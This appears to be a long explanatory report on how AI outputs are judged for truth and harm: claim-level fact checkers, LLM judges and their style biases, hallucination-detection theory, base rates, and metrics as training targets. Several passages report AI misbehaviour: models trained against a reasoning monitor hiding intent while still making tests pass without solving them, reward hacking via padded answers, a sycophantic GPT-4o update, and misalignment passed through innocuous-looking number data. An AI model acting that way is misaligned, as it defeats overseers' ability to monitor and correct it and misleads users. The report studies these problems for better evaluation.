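To detect omissions directly, researchers compare the text with material that contains more information. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) defines a misleading omission in a news preview as a large difference between the impression the preview gives and the account in the full article. Its method also edits the headline to reduce the difference. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a method in which a model uses related material to write out the fact that an article seems to be missing. The method then uses that fact to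 judge whether the article is misinformation.

Knowing what kinds of facts tend to be missing also helps. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) lists eight kinds of omission found in news, including missing background, missing comparisons, unmentioned consequences and understated risks. The knee tablet summary lacks a comparison, and the advertisement for the fund understates a risk.

All of these methods judge content, because they require a model to interpret the text. They also depend on the right material for comparison. For the tablet, that material is the trial report, which contains the placebo result. When a customer asks an assistant which phone to buy, there may be no fuller answer to compare with the reply, so a checker first has to work out what that customer would need to know.

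## How are truth and harm judged directly, and how reliable are the judges?

Judging what a text says requires comparing it with something outside the text, such as search results, a source document, written criteria or an expert's knowledge. Language models now do much of this judging because they can read far more than people can. But they make mistakes, some of which correlate with the surface features that output metrics measure.

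### Checking a text claim by claim

A long answer often mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on all of it isn't very informative. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual alternative of checking each claim separately. Suppose a model writes: "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883. John Roebling designed it, and it was the first bridge across the East River. It connects Manhattan with Queens." A checker would go through five steps.

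1. **Split the text.** A language model breaks the passage into claims that each state one fact. Here there are four: the opening date, the designer, the first crossing and the places it connects. Opinions and instructions drop out, because no evidence could settle them.
2. **Make each claim stand alone.** "It connects Manhattan with Queens" becomes "The Brooklyn Bridge connects Manhattan with Queens", since a search for "it" would find nothing useful.
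3. **Retrieve evidence.** A program looks up each claim on the web or in a reference work.
4. **Decide.** A model reads the claim with its evidence and labels it supported or not supported. Some systems divide the second label into claims that the evidence contradicts and claims on which it is silent.
5. **Aggregate.** The score is the share of claims that have support:

Score = supported claims / all claims

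The bridge connects Manhattan with Brooklyn, so three of the four claims have support and the score is 0.75.

FActScore applied this score to biographies in 2023, with Wikipedia as the evidence, and SAFE switched to web searches in 2024. The score has the same limits in newer systems. It gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong dose of medicine, and it doesn't account for anything the text leaves out. It also depends on how finely the model splits the text into claims. If the model adds "The Brooklyn Bridge is a bridge" and two other trivial claims, the score of the same passage rises to 6/7, or 0.86.

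### How often the checkers are wrong

Splitting a text into claims seems to be the most dependable step, at least for simple texts. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. All but one matched the original answer, 397 made sense on their own, and the model had missed only three claims. But good splitting doesn't guarantee a better final verdict. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting real-world claims improved the verdict when each part had its own matching evidence and a reliable label. With general evidence or unreliable labels, splitting could make no difference or make the verdict worse.

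The most serious mistake is to accept an unsupported claim. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, measured how often this happens on 6,954 human-labelled claims. Their system, EAVer, groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low and reuses what it finds. They compared it with older checkers, which ran on GPT-4.1 or on models trained for the task, and with models that judged the claims from memory.

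| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims passed as supported |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE (2024) | 106.9 | 66% |
| FActScore (2023) | 35.9 | 47% |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | 15.6 | 36% |
| EAVer (2026) | 3.1 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 without search | 0 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 42% |

Even the best systems passed more than a third of the unsupported claims. The rates are only roughly comparable, because each checker split the answers into claims in its own way and the researchers could score only claims that matched labelled ones. Searching did not consistently help. SAFE, which searches for evidence, passed more unsupported claims than GPT-4.1 did from memory, but on a second test set it passed fewer, 64 percent compared with 74 percent.

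Search results can mislead a checker when they are nearly relevant. EAVer was right on 85 percent of claims when its confidence was high, 80 percent when it was low, and 67 percent when it was in between. Zheng and colleagues give the example of checking whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. A search finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and the checker can easily confuse the year of the prize with the year it was presented. Claims about obscure names and technical terms lead to narrower searches and better evidence.

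Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *ElementCheck* that more search results didn't help GPT-4o-mini recognise unsupported sentences. It recognised 16 percent of them with ten results per sentence and 11 percent with twenty. A second search aimed at the uncertain parts of a sentence raised the figure from 16 to 52 percent, but the share of supported sentences GPT-4o-mini recognised fell from 95 to 89 percent. The researchers also tested three checkers with the newer GPT-5.1. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of supported and unsupported sentences they got right, was between 63 and 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the errors may reflect the labels, since whether a claim has support depends partly on which pages the labellers found.

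A checker with many wrong verdicts can still give a nearly correct score. Suppose a text contains 80 true and 20 false claims, and the checker passes 7 of the false ones and rejects 8 of the true ones. Its score is 0.79, close to the correct 0.80, but 15 of its 100 verdicts are wrong. Such a checker may be good enough to compare two models on thousands of answers, but a reader can't rely on it to identify which sentences are false.

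### Checking against a supplied source

When a model has summarised a document, the checker can skip the search and compare each claim in the summary with that document. This tests whether the document supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. Suppose the minutes of a meeting record that a committee postponed a vote until May, and the summary adds that two members were ill. That may well be true, but the minutes don't support it. If the minutes give the wrong month, a summary that copies the mistake will pass.

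Models are very good at judging whether a source states a claim when the source is a single sentence. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to make this judgment when building their test set. Two people independently checked 500 of the sentence-claim pairs and agreed with the model on 97.4 and 95.2 percent of them.

Judging claims against longer evidence is harder. Zheng and colleagues built 794 training examples from cases in which EAVer had retrieved enough evidence to reach the right verdict but still reached the wrong one. In about half, the system had passed an unsupported claim, and in the rest it had rejected a supported one. Training one version of the system on these examples only reduced the share of unsupported claims it passed from 38.5 to 34.2 percent.

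Small models trained only to compare two texts, such as AlignScore, need less computing and can agree well with people on short answers. But Wang and colleagues note that these models do much worse on kinds of text they weren't trained on, so an operator would need to test a model on the documents it will check.

### LLM judges with written criteria

Whether a reply is harmful or misleading often depends on the whole reply, so checking each claim separately isn't enough. An LLM judge receives the request, one or two replies and a set of instructions, then scores a reply or chooses the better of two. The instructions may contain a general question, such as which reply is more helpful, or a list of specific criteria. For a question about a child's fever, a doctor could write the criteria "names the symptoms that need urgent care" and "does not recommend an adult dose". The judge then has narrower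 questions to answer and can use the doctor's knowledge to assess every reply.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested several ways of instructing judges on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of pairs of chatbot replies that people have ranked. In the most successful method, the judge reasoned step by step and scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before choosing. The judge also compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts differed. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose by 11.5 percentage points to 69.5 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71.0 percent. Some of the gain may have come from the tie rule rather than the criteria, because people called some of the pairs ties and producing more ties can therefore raise agreement.

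Agreement figures also need a correction for chance. Cohen's kappa makes it as follows:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If a judge picks the correct reply from two 67 percent of the time and chance would give 50 percent, kappa is 0.17/0.50, or 0.34.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with human experts on 79 to 85 percent of comparisons, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.38 and 0.51. Chance agreement, which the paper gives as the reason, can't explain the whole gap, because with three equally common labels (first reply, second reply or tie), 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. Ties are a more likely cause. The agreement figures exclude the comparisons that people called ties, while kappa seems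 to include them, and a judge that rarely calls a tie will get most of those wrong.

A judge can be consistent without being right, just as a model can repeat the same false answer. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge in the study, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with its own earlier verdicts. But it chose replies in one position about 69 percent of the time, when an unbiased judge would have chosen each position equally often.

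### Panels of people

In a panel, several people assess the same text independently, and researchers measure how often they agree before combining the verdicts. When a mistake is hard to notice, the panel needs experts. Adding more hurried raters, like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, wouldn't help much because they would tend to miss the same errors.

How often people agree depends mostly on the question. In the studies described earlier, people nearly always agreed on whether a model had refused a request, but hardly more often than chance on whether a reply was misleading. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two replies was better more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

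If two experts disagree on a fifth of the pairs, no judge can match both of them on those pairs, which limits what a comparison with people can reveal about a judge. Questions with a provably correct answer don't have this problem, and they distinguish between judges far better. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, the kappas of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench, so a judge that shares people's preferences may still be poor at recognising errors.

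### Why the output alone is not enough

The sentence "The museum closes at six today" may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday, so its wording alone is not enough to judge whether it is true. An LLM judge without search has some outside information because it retains part of its training text, but that text may be out of date or contain the same misconceptions that led to errors in the model being judged.

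Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, investigated what kind of outside information a detector needs. They describe detection as a mathematical game with a list of possible worlds, one of which is the real one. Each world is a set of true statements. The model being tested hallucinates if it can produce any statement that is false in the real world.

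The detector is given the list of possible worlds and can check, for any statement, whether the model can produce it. It also receives the true statements one at a time, in any order, and every true statement appears eventually. After each one, it outputs a guess about whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

Their example uses whole numbers as statements. In the first possible world all multiples of 1 are true, in the second all multiples of 2, in the third all multiples of 3, and so on. If the real world is the second, the true statements are the even numbers. A model that produces the multiples of 4 then never hallucinates, because they are all even, but one that produces the multiples of 3 does, because some of them, such as 3 and 9, are odd.

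Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can always recognize hallucinations exactly when the same true statements are enough to identify the real world from a list of possible worlds. Anyone who knows which world is real can check a model's statements against it. Conversely, anyone with a working detector can discard every world that lacks a statement already seen, then use the detector to test each remaining world for hallucinations as if it were a model. As more true statements are seen, the first world on the list that passes will eventually be the real one.

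Identification is possible for very few collections of worlds. The paper wrongly lists detection as impossible for the collection in which each world's true statements are the multiples of a different number. In that collection, the smallest number seen so far eventually identifies the world. For example, if 2 appears and 1 never does, the true statements are the multiples of 2.

A different collection does make detection impossible. In one world all the even numbers are true, and in the others the true numbers stop at 2, at 4, at 6 and so on. The model can produce every even number. An adversary shows the detector the number 2 again and again. The real world may be the one that stops at 2, so the detector must eventually guess that the model hallucinates. The adversary then adds 4 and repeats both numbers until the detector guesses this again, then adds 6, and so on. Every even number eventually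 appears, so the model never hallucinated, but the detector keeps guessing that it did.

Labelled false statements make detection possible for every such collection. If the detector is given every statement, marked true or false, it only has to check whether the model can produce a false one. In the last example, a label marking 4 as false would prove that this model hallucinates.

The theorem rests on several idealisations:

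- Every statement is plainly true or false, and the examples contain no mistakes.
- The model produces statements without a prompt.
- The detector has unlimited time and computing power.
- It only has to be right eventually, and it need not know when that point has come.

Karbasi and colleagues argue that these assumptions mostly make the detector's task easier, so a negative result should carry over to real systems. The assumptions also weaken the positive result in practice, because real experts can label only some false statements and will mislabel a few. The negative result is about detectors that judge everything a model can say without error. It doesn't rule out a detector that ranks false answers above true ones 80 percent of the time, which may still be useful.

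### Do judges prefer long, formatted and confident answers?

A judge with the right evidence may still be influenced by an answer's style. Researchers measure this by changing the style while trying to keep the content the same.

Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers that should have tied. In some pairs, one answer was the other expanded to about 2.8 times its length. In others, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one. For example, a judge that never called a tie and chose the markdown answer 88 percent of the time would score +0.76.

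| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of the AI judges. It could be a real advantage if it made answers easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the formatted pairs. In this small sample, they preferred markdown 57 percent of the time on average, well below the 73 to 97 percent for every AI judge except GPT-4o.

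Neither answer in these pairs was better. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested whether style can make a judge choose the worse answer. They took pairs that people had ranked, added a feature such as confident wording to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. A strong model then checked that the better answer was still better. For an early judge and one from 2025, the table shows the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after these changes.

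| Feature added to the worse answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 66.0% | 11.2% |
| Attractive formatting | 41.1% | 22.1% |
| Agreement with the user | 39.7% | 8.1% |
| Confident wording | 35.3% | 5.9% |
| Citations | 28.2% | 3.1% |
| Average of all twelve tests | 35.2% | 10.2% |

Even these figures may overstate the newer judge's bias. Across all the tests, 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong but 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by about 22 points, because 1,087 of its verdicts became wrong and only 118 became correct.

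People share some of these preferences, including the trust in longer explanations that Steyvers and colleagues found. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, therefore compares judges with people. GPT-4o-mini chose the longer reply 11.3 percentage points more often than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B chose it slightly less often. When people called a pair a tie and the judge didn't, the judge chose the longer reply 68.7 percent of the time. Judges also favoured the first reply. When asked which of two replies was safer, with each pair shown in both orders, they chose whichever came first both times for 14.3 percent of pairs and whichever came second both times for 1.9 percent.

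Familiar wording may also sway a judge. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri reported in 2024 that models rated text with low perplexity more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. The scores of a judge with this bias partly reflect perplexity, an output metric, rather than content. The bias could also explain why judges tend to favour related models, whose wording is more predictable to them. In *Caesar* (2026), which compares systems that research a question on the web, the Gemini judge scored full answers from its own family 1.35 points higher than the other judges did, and the Claude judge scored its own family's 0.98 points higher. Average scores for full answers ranged from about 15 to 26, so the effect was modest. This was a side analysis with few systems, and factors other than familiarity may explain the preference.

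### Newer judges

Judges have become much better at recognising correct answers. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o, from May 2024, chose the correct answer in 67 percent of pairs, with a kappa of 0.31. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, reached 81 percent and 0.61, even though Norman and colleagues had turned off its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached 96 percent and 0.88. On MT-Bench, which measures preferences, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same.

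The same study reports that length bias has nearly disappeared, with a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. But the study didn't vary length while keeping the content fixed, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. If the better answers in MT-Bench tend to be longer, even an unbiased judge should show some correlation. Several of the same models did prefer longer answers in Soumik's controlled pairs.

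Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran controlled tests on five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two from 2024. They counted how many more verdicts changed when they altered the presentation than when they repeated the same prompt. Reversing the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for the 2024 judges, but at most 6 for any 2026 judge.

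The older judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rewarded padding, while all five of the 2026 judges penalised it, sometimes so strongly that they rejected the better answer. A benchmark that pads only the worse answer would miss this error, because penalising padding would then favour the correct choice. Lukassen and colleagues therefore padded the better answers as well.

The new judges were at least as sensitive to emotional tone and citations as the old ones. They often stopped choosing the better answer when it was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, or when it contained an invented citation. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, and a judge should perhaps mark down an answer that cites a nonexistent reference. In the tests of tone, both answers were factually correct and differed mainly in clarity, so a judge that switched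 between them didn't approve a false answer.

The study also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. A typical LLM judge from 2026 costs 37 times as much. But all eight models favoured answers in one position, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent. The models' probabilities partly indicated which verdicts were unreliable. In most of the tests, changing the presentation changed 30 percent of verdicts with a probability below 0.6, compared with 3 percent of those above 0.9. The exceptions were tests that changed the tone or citations of the better answer, which often reversed confident verdicts too.

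Some of these biases are easy to reduce. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the effect of position, but requires twice as many judgments. Rewriting both answers in the same plain format before judging should reduce the effect of markdown, as long as the rewriting doesn't change what they say. Other weaknesses, such as the tendency described earlier to overrate empty affirmations, need different remedies.

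### Harm that no reader can see

Even a perfect judge of meaning would miss some harmful text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the numbers and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. A model trained to misbehave passed on its misbehaviour in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

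A list of numbers contains no false or misleading claims and no dangerous advice, so a content judge would be right to pass it. The trait did not pass between models built on different base models, which suggests that statistical patterns specific to the model carried it, rather than anything a reader could understand. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that training data can pass a content screen and still make a model misaligned. Developers who train one model on text from another therefore have to test how the new model behaves, however carefully they have checked the text.

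## Where should metrics and content judgements be kept apart?

Judging content takes time and judges make mistakes, so most working systems also use metrics. Metrics work well for tasks such as deciding which outputs a person should read first, but they are a poor basis for labels, decisions, scores or rewards that should depend on what the text says.

### Labels for testing a detector

Santilli and colleagues proved that a detector can look accurate just because its labels share its biases. Even a strict rule such as exact matching produces mistaken labels. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a valid answer fails an exact match if the list of accepted answers omits it, so a failed match doesn't prove that the model hallucinated.

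Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers used Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, to label training data, trained models on those labels, and then graded the models with Perspective again. If a developer also filters training text with Perspective, and it wrongly rates a dialect as toxic, the filter removes text in that dialect. The new model then rarely writes in the dialect, and Perspective gives it a good score. Because the mistake improves the score, nobody relying on the score would notice it.

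A tester can avoid this in four steps:

1. Write down what counts as false, misleading or harmful before computing any scores.
2. Have people label a random sample of outputs without seeing the detector's scores. Refusals and replies such as "I don't know" need their own category.
3. If a language model labels the remaining outputs, choose one that isn't part of the detector, and compare its labels with people's on the sample.
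4. Check whether its mistakes depend on the detector's scores.

The last step is to split 200 answers that people judged to be right into the 100 with the lowest risk scores and the 100 with the highest. If the labelling model wrongly rejects 4 of the first group and 5 of the second, its mistakes have little to do with the detector's scores. If it rejects 4 and 25, the detector's measured accuracy is inflated because its high scores match the labelling mistakes. Answers that people judged to be wrong need the same check.

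Santilli and colleagues recommend rechecking an LLM judge against human judgements for each new task or dataset. They suggest that writing style could influence both a judge and a detector that relies on the model's stated confidence, and this shared bias is harder to notice than one based on length.

### Alarms and base rates

Suppose a model writes 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are harmful. A detector catches 80 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It flags 160 outputs correctly and 980 wrongly, so only 14 percent of its flags are correct, and it misses 40 harmful outputs.

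The share of alarms that are right is the detector's precision:

Precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the base rate, r is the share of harmful outputs the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless outputs it flags. With r and f fixed at 80 and 10 percent, precision depends entirely on the base rate:

| Harmful outputs in 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
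| 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| 200 | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

Many test sets contain roughly equal numbers of good and bad examples. A detector with 89 percent precision on such a set could have only 14 percent precision in use, where 200 in 10,000 outputs are harmful, even if its error rates stayed the same. For half its alarms to be right in use, it would have to flag only 1.6 percent of the harmless outputs instead of 10 percent.

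The detector is still useful for choosing what to read. About one in seven flagged outputs is harmful, compared with one in fifty overall. At two minutes per output, reading only the flagged outputs takes 38 hours and finds 160 harmful ones, while reading everything takes 333 hours. But an operator who automatically deletes every flagged output will delete 980 harmless ones, and one who treats every unflagged output as safe will let 40 harmful ones reach users.

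Readers must check many unflagged outputs to estimate how many harmful ones the detector missed. It left 8,860 outputs unflagged, and a random sample of 500 of them would contain none of the 40 harmful ones about one time in ten. Even if readers find nothing harmful in the sample, they can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 0.6 percent, which would still allow about 53 harmful outputs. Missing 40 harmful outputs may be tolerable if they are rude replies, but probably not if they are wrong drug doses.

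A program can use fixed rules to check by itself whether a reply is under 200 words or in a format that other software can read. A proof checker can also establish that a formal proof is valid, though someone still has to read the formal statement to see whether it expresses the intended theorem.

### Separate scores for format, length, truth and harm

An overall score can hide differences that matter to users. Suppose two models are marked out of 100 for format, safety and truth. The first gets 95, 95 and 65, and the second gets 75, 95 and 85. Both average 85, but the second is the better choice for someone asking about medicines because it scores higher for truth.

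In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1 percent required a structured format, such as a particular arrangement of data fields. A model that knows the answer but breaks the format can lose the point. They recommend testing the format separately and letting the model try again, so that the main score measures only the intended ability.

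Separating the scores is harder when a judge simply picks the better of two answers, because that one verdict can reflect accuracy, length and layout together. Statisticians can estimate the effect of length with a regression, which in its simplest form is

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + bd

P is the chance that a model's answer wins, d is how much longer that answer is than the competing one, and b is the effect of length. The program estimates a and b from many comparisons with different values of d, then sets d to zero to predict how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. Suppose a model wins 60 percent of comparisons, its answers are typically one unit longer, and b is 0.3. The left side is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, and subtracting 0.3 for length gives an a of 0.105. The length-controlled win rate is then about 53 percent.

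In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues applied a more detailed version that also accounts for each instruction's difficulty and limits the influence of extreme differences in length. They told a version of GPT-4 to be more or less wordy and compared the results with its ordinary answers. Its win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent before the correction and from 41.9 to 51.6 percent after it.

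Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, introduced a similar correction, called style control, in 2024. The site rates models by fitting a regression to the votes, and style control adds variables for the differences between the two responses in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest effect of the four. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

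The main objection to these length corrections is that they can remove real quality. A longer answer about a child's fever may be better because it names the symptoms that need urgent care. If a model's longer answers often contain such information, the regression attributes some of the information's value to length. In the knee tablet example, the honest summary was nine words longer than the misleading one. The regression also can't show how good shorter versions of the model's answers would have been, because shortening them might have removed the warnings.

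An evaluator should publish the win rate with and without the style correction, and report accuracy and harm separately. If the corrected rate is much lower, people can compare versions of the same answer that differ only in length or layout. This takes more work than a regression, but it tests the effect of style directly.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two checks from psychological testing that also work here. Scores meant to measure the same thing should agree (convergent validity), and scores meant to measure different things should be distinguishable (discriminant validity). A truth score should therefore correlate closely with experts' verdicts. If it correlates just as closely with word count, the evaluator can't tell whether it measures truth or length.

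### When a metric becomes a training target

Training a model on a metric can make the metric no longer reflect quality. Goodhart's law usually states that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Suppose people prefer the longer answers in a collection because those answers contain more facts, and a developer then rewards a model with 1 point for a correct answer and 0.01 points for each word. The model can gain as many points by adding 100 words of padding as by getting another answer right, and padding is easier to learn.

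In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues studied training on human preferences in three settings and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary preference training had made over the starting model. That improvement was in simulated preferences, so it doesn't show that the answers became more accurate.

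Length can also grow when the reward depends only on correctness. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that this made wrong answers in particular grow longer during training. When they removed this division and a second adjustment, wrong answers became much shorter and the model remained about as accurate.

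User approval can also fail as a target. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in standard tests and a trial with users, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway. The company has since committed to blocking a release over such concerns even when the measured results are good.

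Judgements of content can also become unreliable once developers train on them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to read another's reasoning and identify cheating on programming tasks, such as making tests pass without solving the problem. When they also penalised the reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model learned to hide its intentions and often continued to cheat. They recommend not putting strong training pressure directly on the reasoning, so that it remains useful for monitoring.

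Developers need at least one check that they use neither for training nor for choosing between versions of a model. They should also track the length and format of answers throughout training. If reward and answer length rise while accuracy on the reserved check stays flat, the model has probably learned to satisfy the metric.

### Scoring "I don't know"

Scoring models on accuracy, the share of questions they answer correctly, can encourage false statements. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

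OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of that research for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns below subtract 1 or 3 points for each wrong answer per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | −51 | −201 |

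By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing the penalty to match the confidence that a task requires. If the model should answer only when it is more than t likely to be right, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). For a model whose chance of being right is p, the expected score of answering is

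p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile only if this is more than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t.

If the threshold t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2.) When a model is 80 percent likely to be right, answering earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70 percent, the average is −0.2 points, so abstaining is better. The penalty rises to 9 points at a threshold of 0.9 and falls to zero at a threshold of zero, where the score is ordinary accuracy.

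Exams have long used such penalties. Under the proposal, the question itself should also state the rule, so that the model can guess in a quiz and abstain when errors would have serious consequences. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent.

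The table shows what the safeguard did when the questions didn't mention a scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers can be calculated from the published scores with and without a 1-point penalty.

| Model | Right, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
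| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard removed a third to two thirds of the wrong answers, but a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to reject it. It raised every model's score by 3 to 12 points per 100 questions when the questions included a stated penalty of 1 point. It also raised the scores slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case the researchers had changed the procedure so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

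Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores. A stated rule can help a model decide when to answer based on its confidence, but the model still needs a good estimate of that confidence.

Training can use the same idea. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

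The rule is a limited measure of truth because, like the claim-by-claim score described earlier, it treats every error as equally serious and ignores omissions. It depends on telling the model how confident it should be before answering, which people seldom do. It also depends on someone recognising wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues note that a language model used as the marker may accept a bluff as correct.

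### What guidance on evaluation recommends

Much of the advice on testing AI concerns construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the benchmarks, 81.3 percent used exact matching for at least some scores, while 17.1 percent used LLM judges and 13.0 percent used human ratings. About half (53.4 percent) came with evidence of their validity, and only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it may not reflect those companies' current practice.

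Exact matching is reasonable when a question has one short answer. It is harder to justify for a property such as harmlessness, which the review cites as a concept with a disputed definition. Two benchmarks can both report harmlessness scores but measure different things, so the review advises developers to define the property precisely and state what the benchmark leaves out.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance titled *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST says automated benchmarks can't meet every objective but may be particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short.

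The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from ten members including the United States, the European Union and Japan, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It warns that evaluators who decide to automate can end up measuring whatever a machine can easily score instead of what they wanted to know. It advises them to treat automation as an explicit choice, compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample, and use automated tests for screening alongside periodic human review.

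This guidance mostly covers tests of what a model can do. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave, both of which matter for harmful output. It also allows limited use of phrase matching to help people find refusals in large sets of test records.

NIST has since proposed a draft four-stage method for organisations to design tests around their own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This suits judgements of harm, because a bank and a children's hospital need to watch for different kinds of harmful output.

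### The case for combining them

If metrics and content judgements are kept strictly apart and experts are the only check on content, most outputs will go unchecked. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* describes expert graders as the best standard for quality but also as costly and slow, and a chat service can't wait for an expert before every reply.

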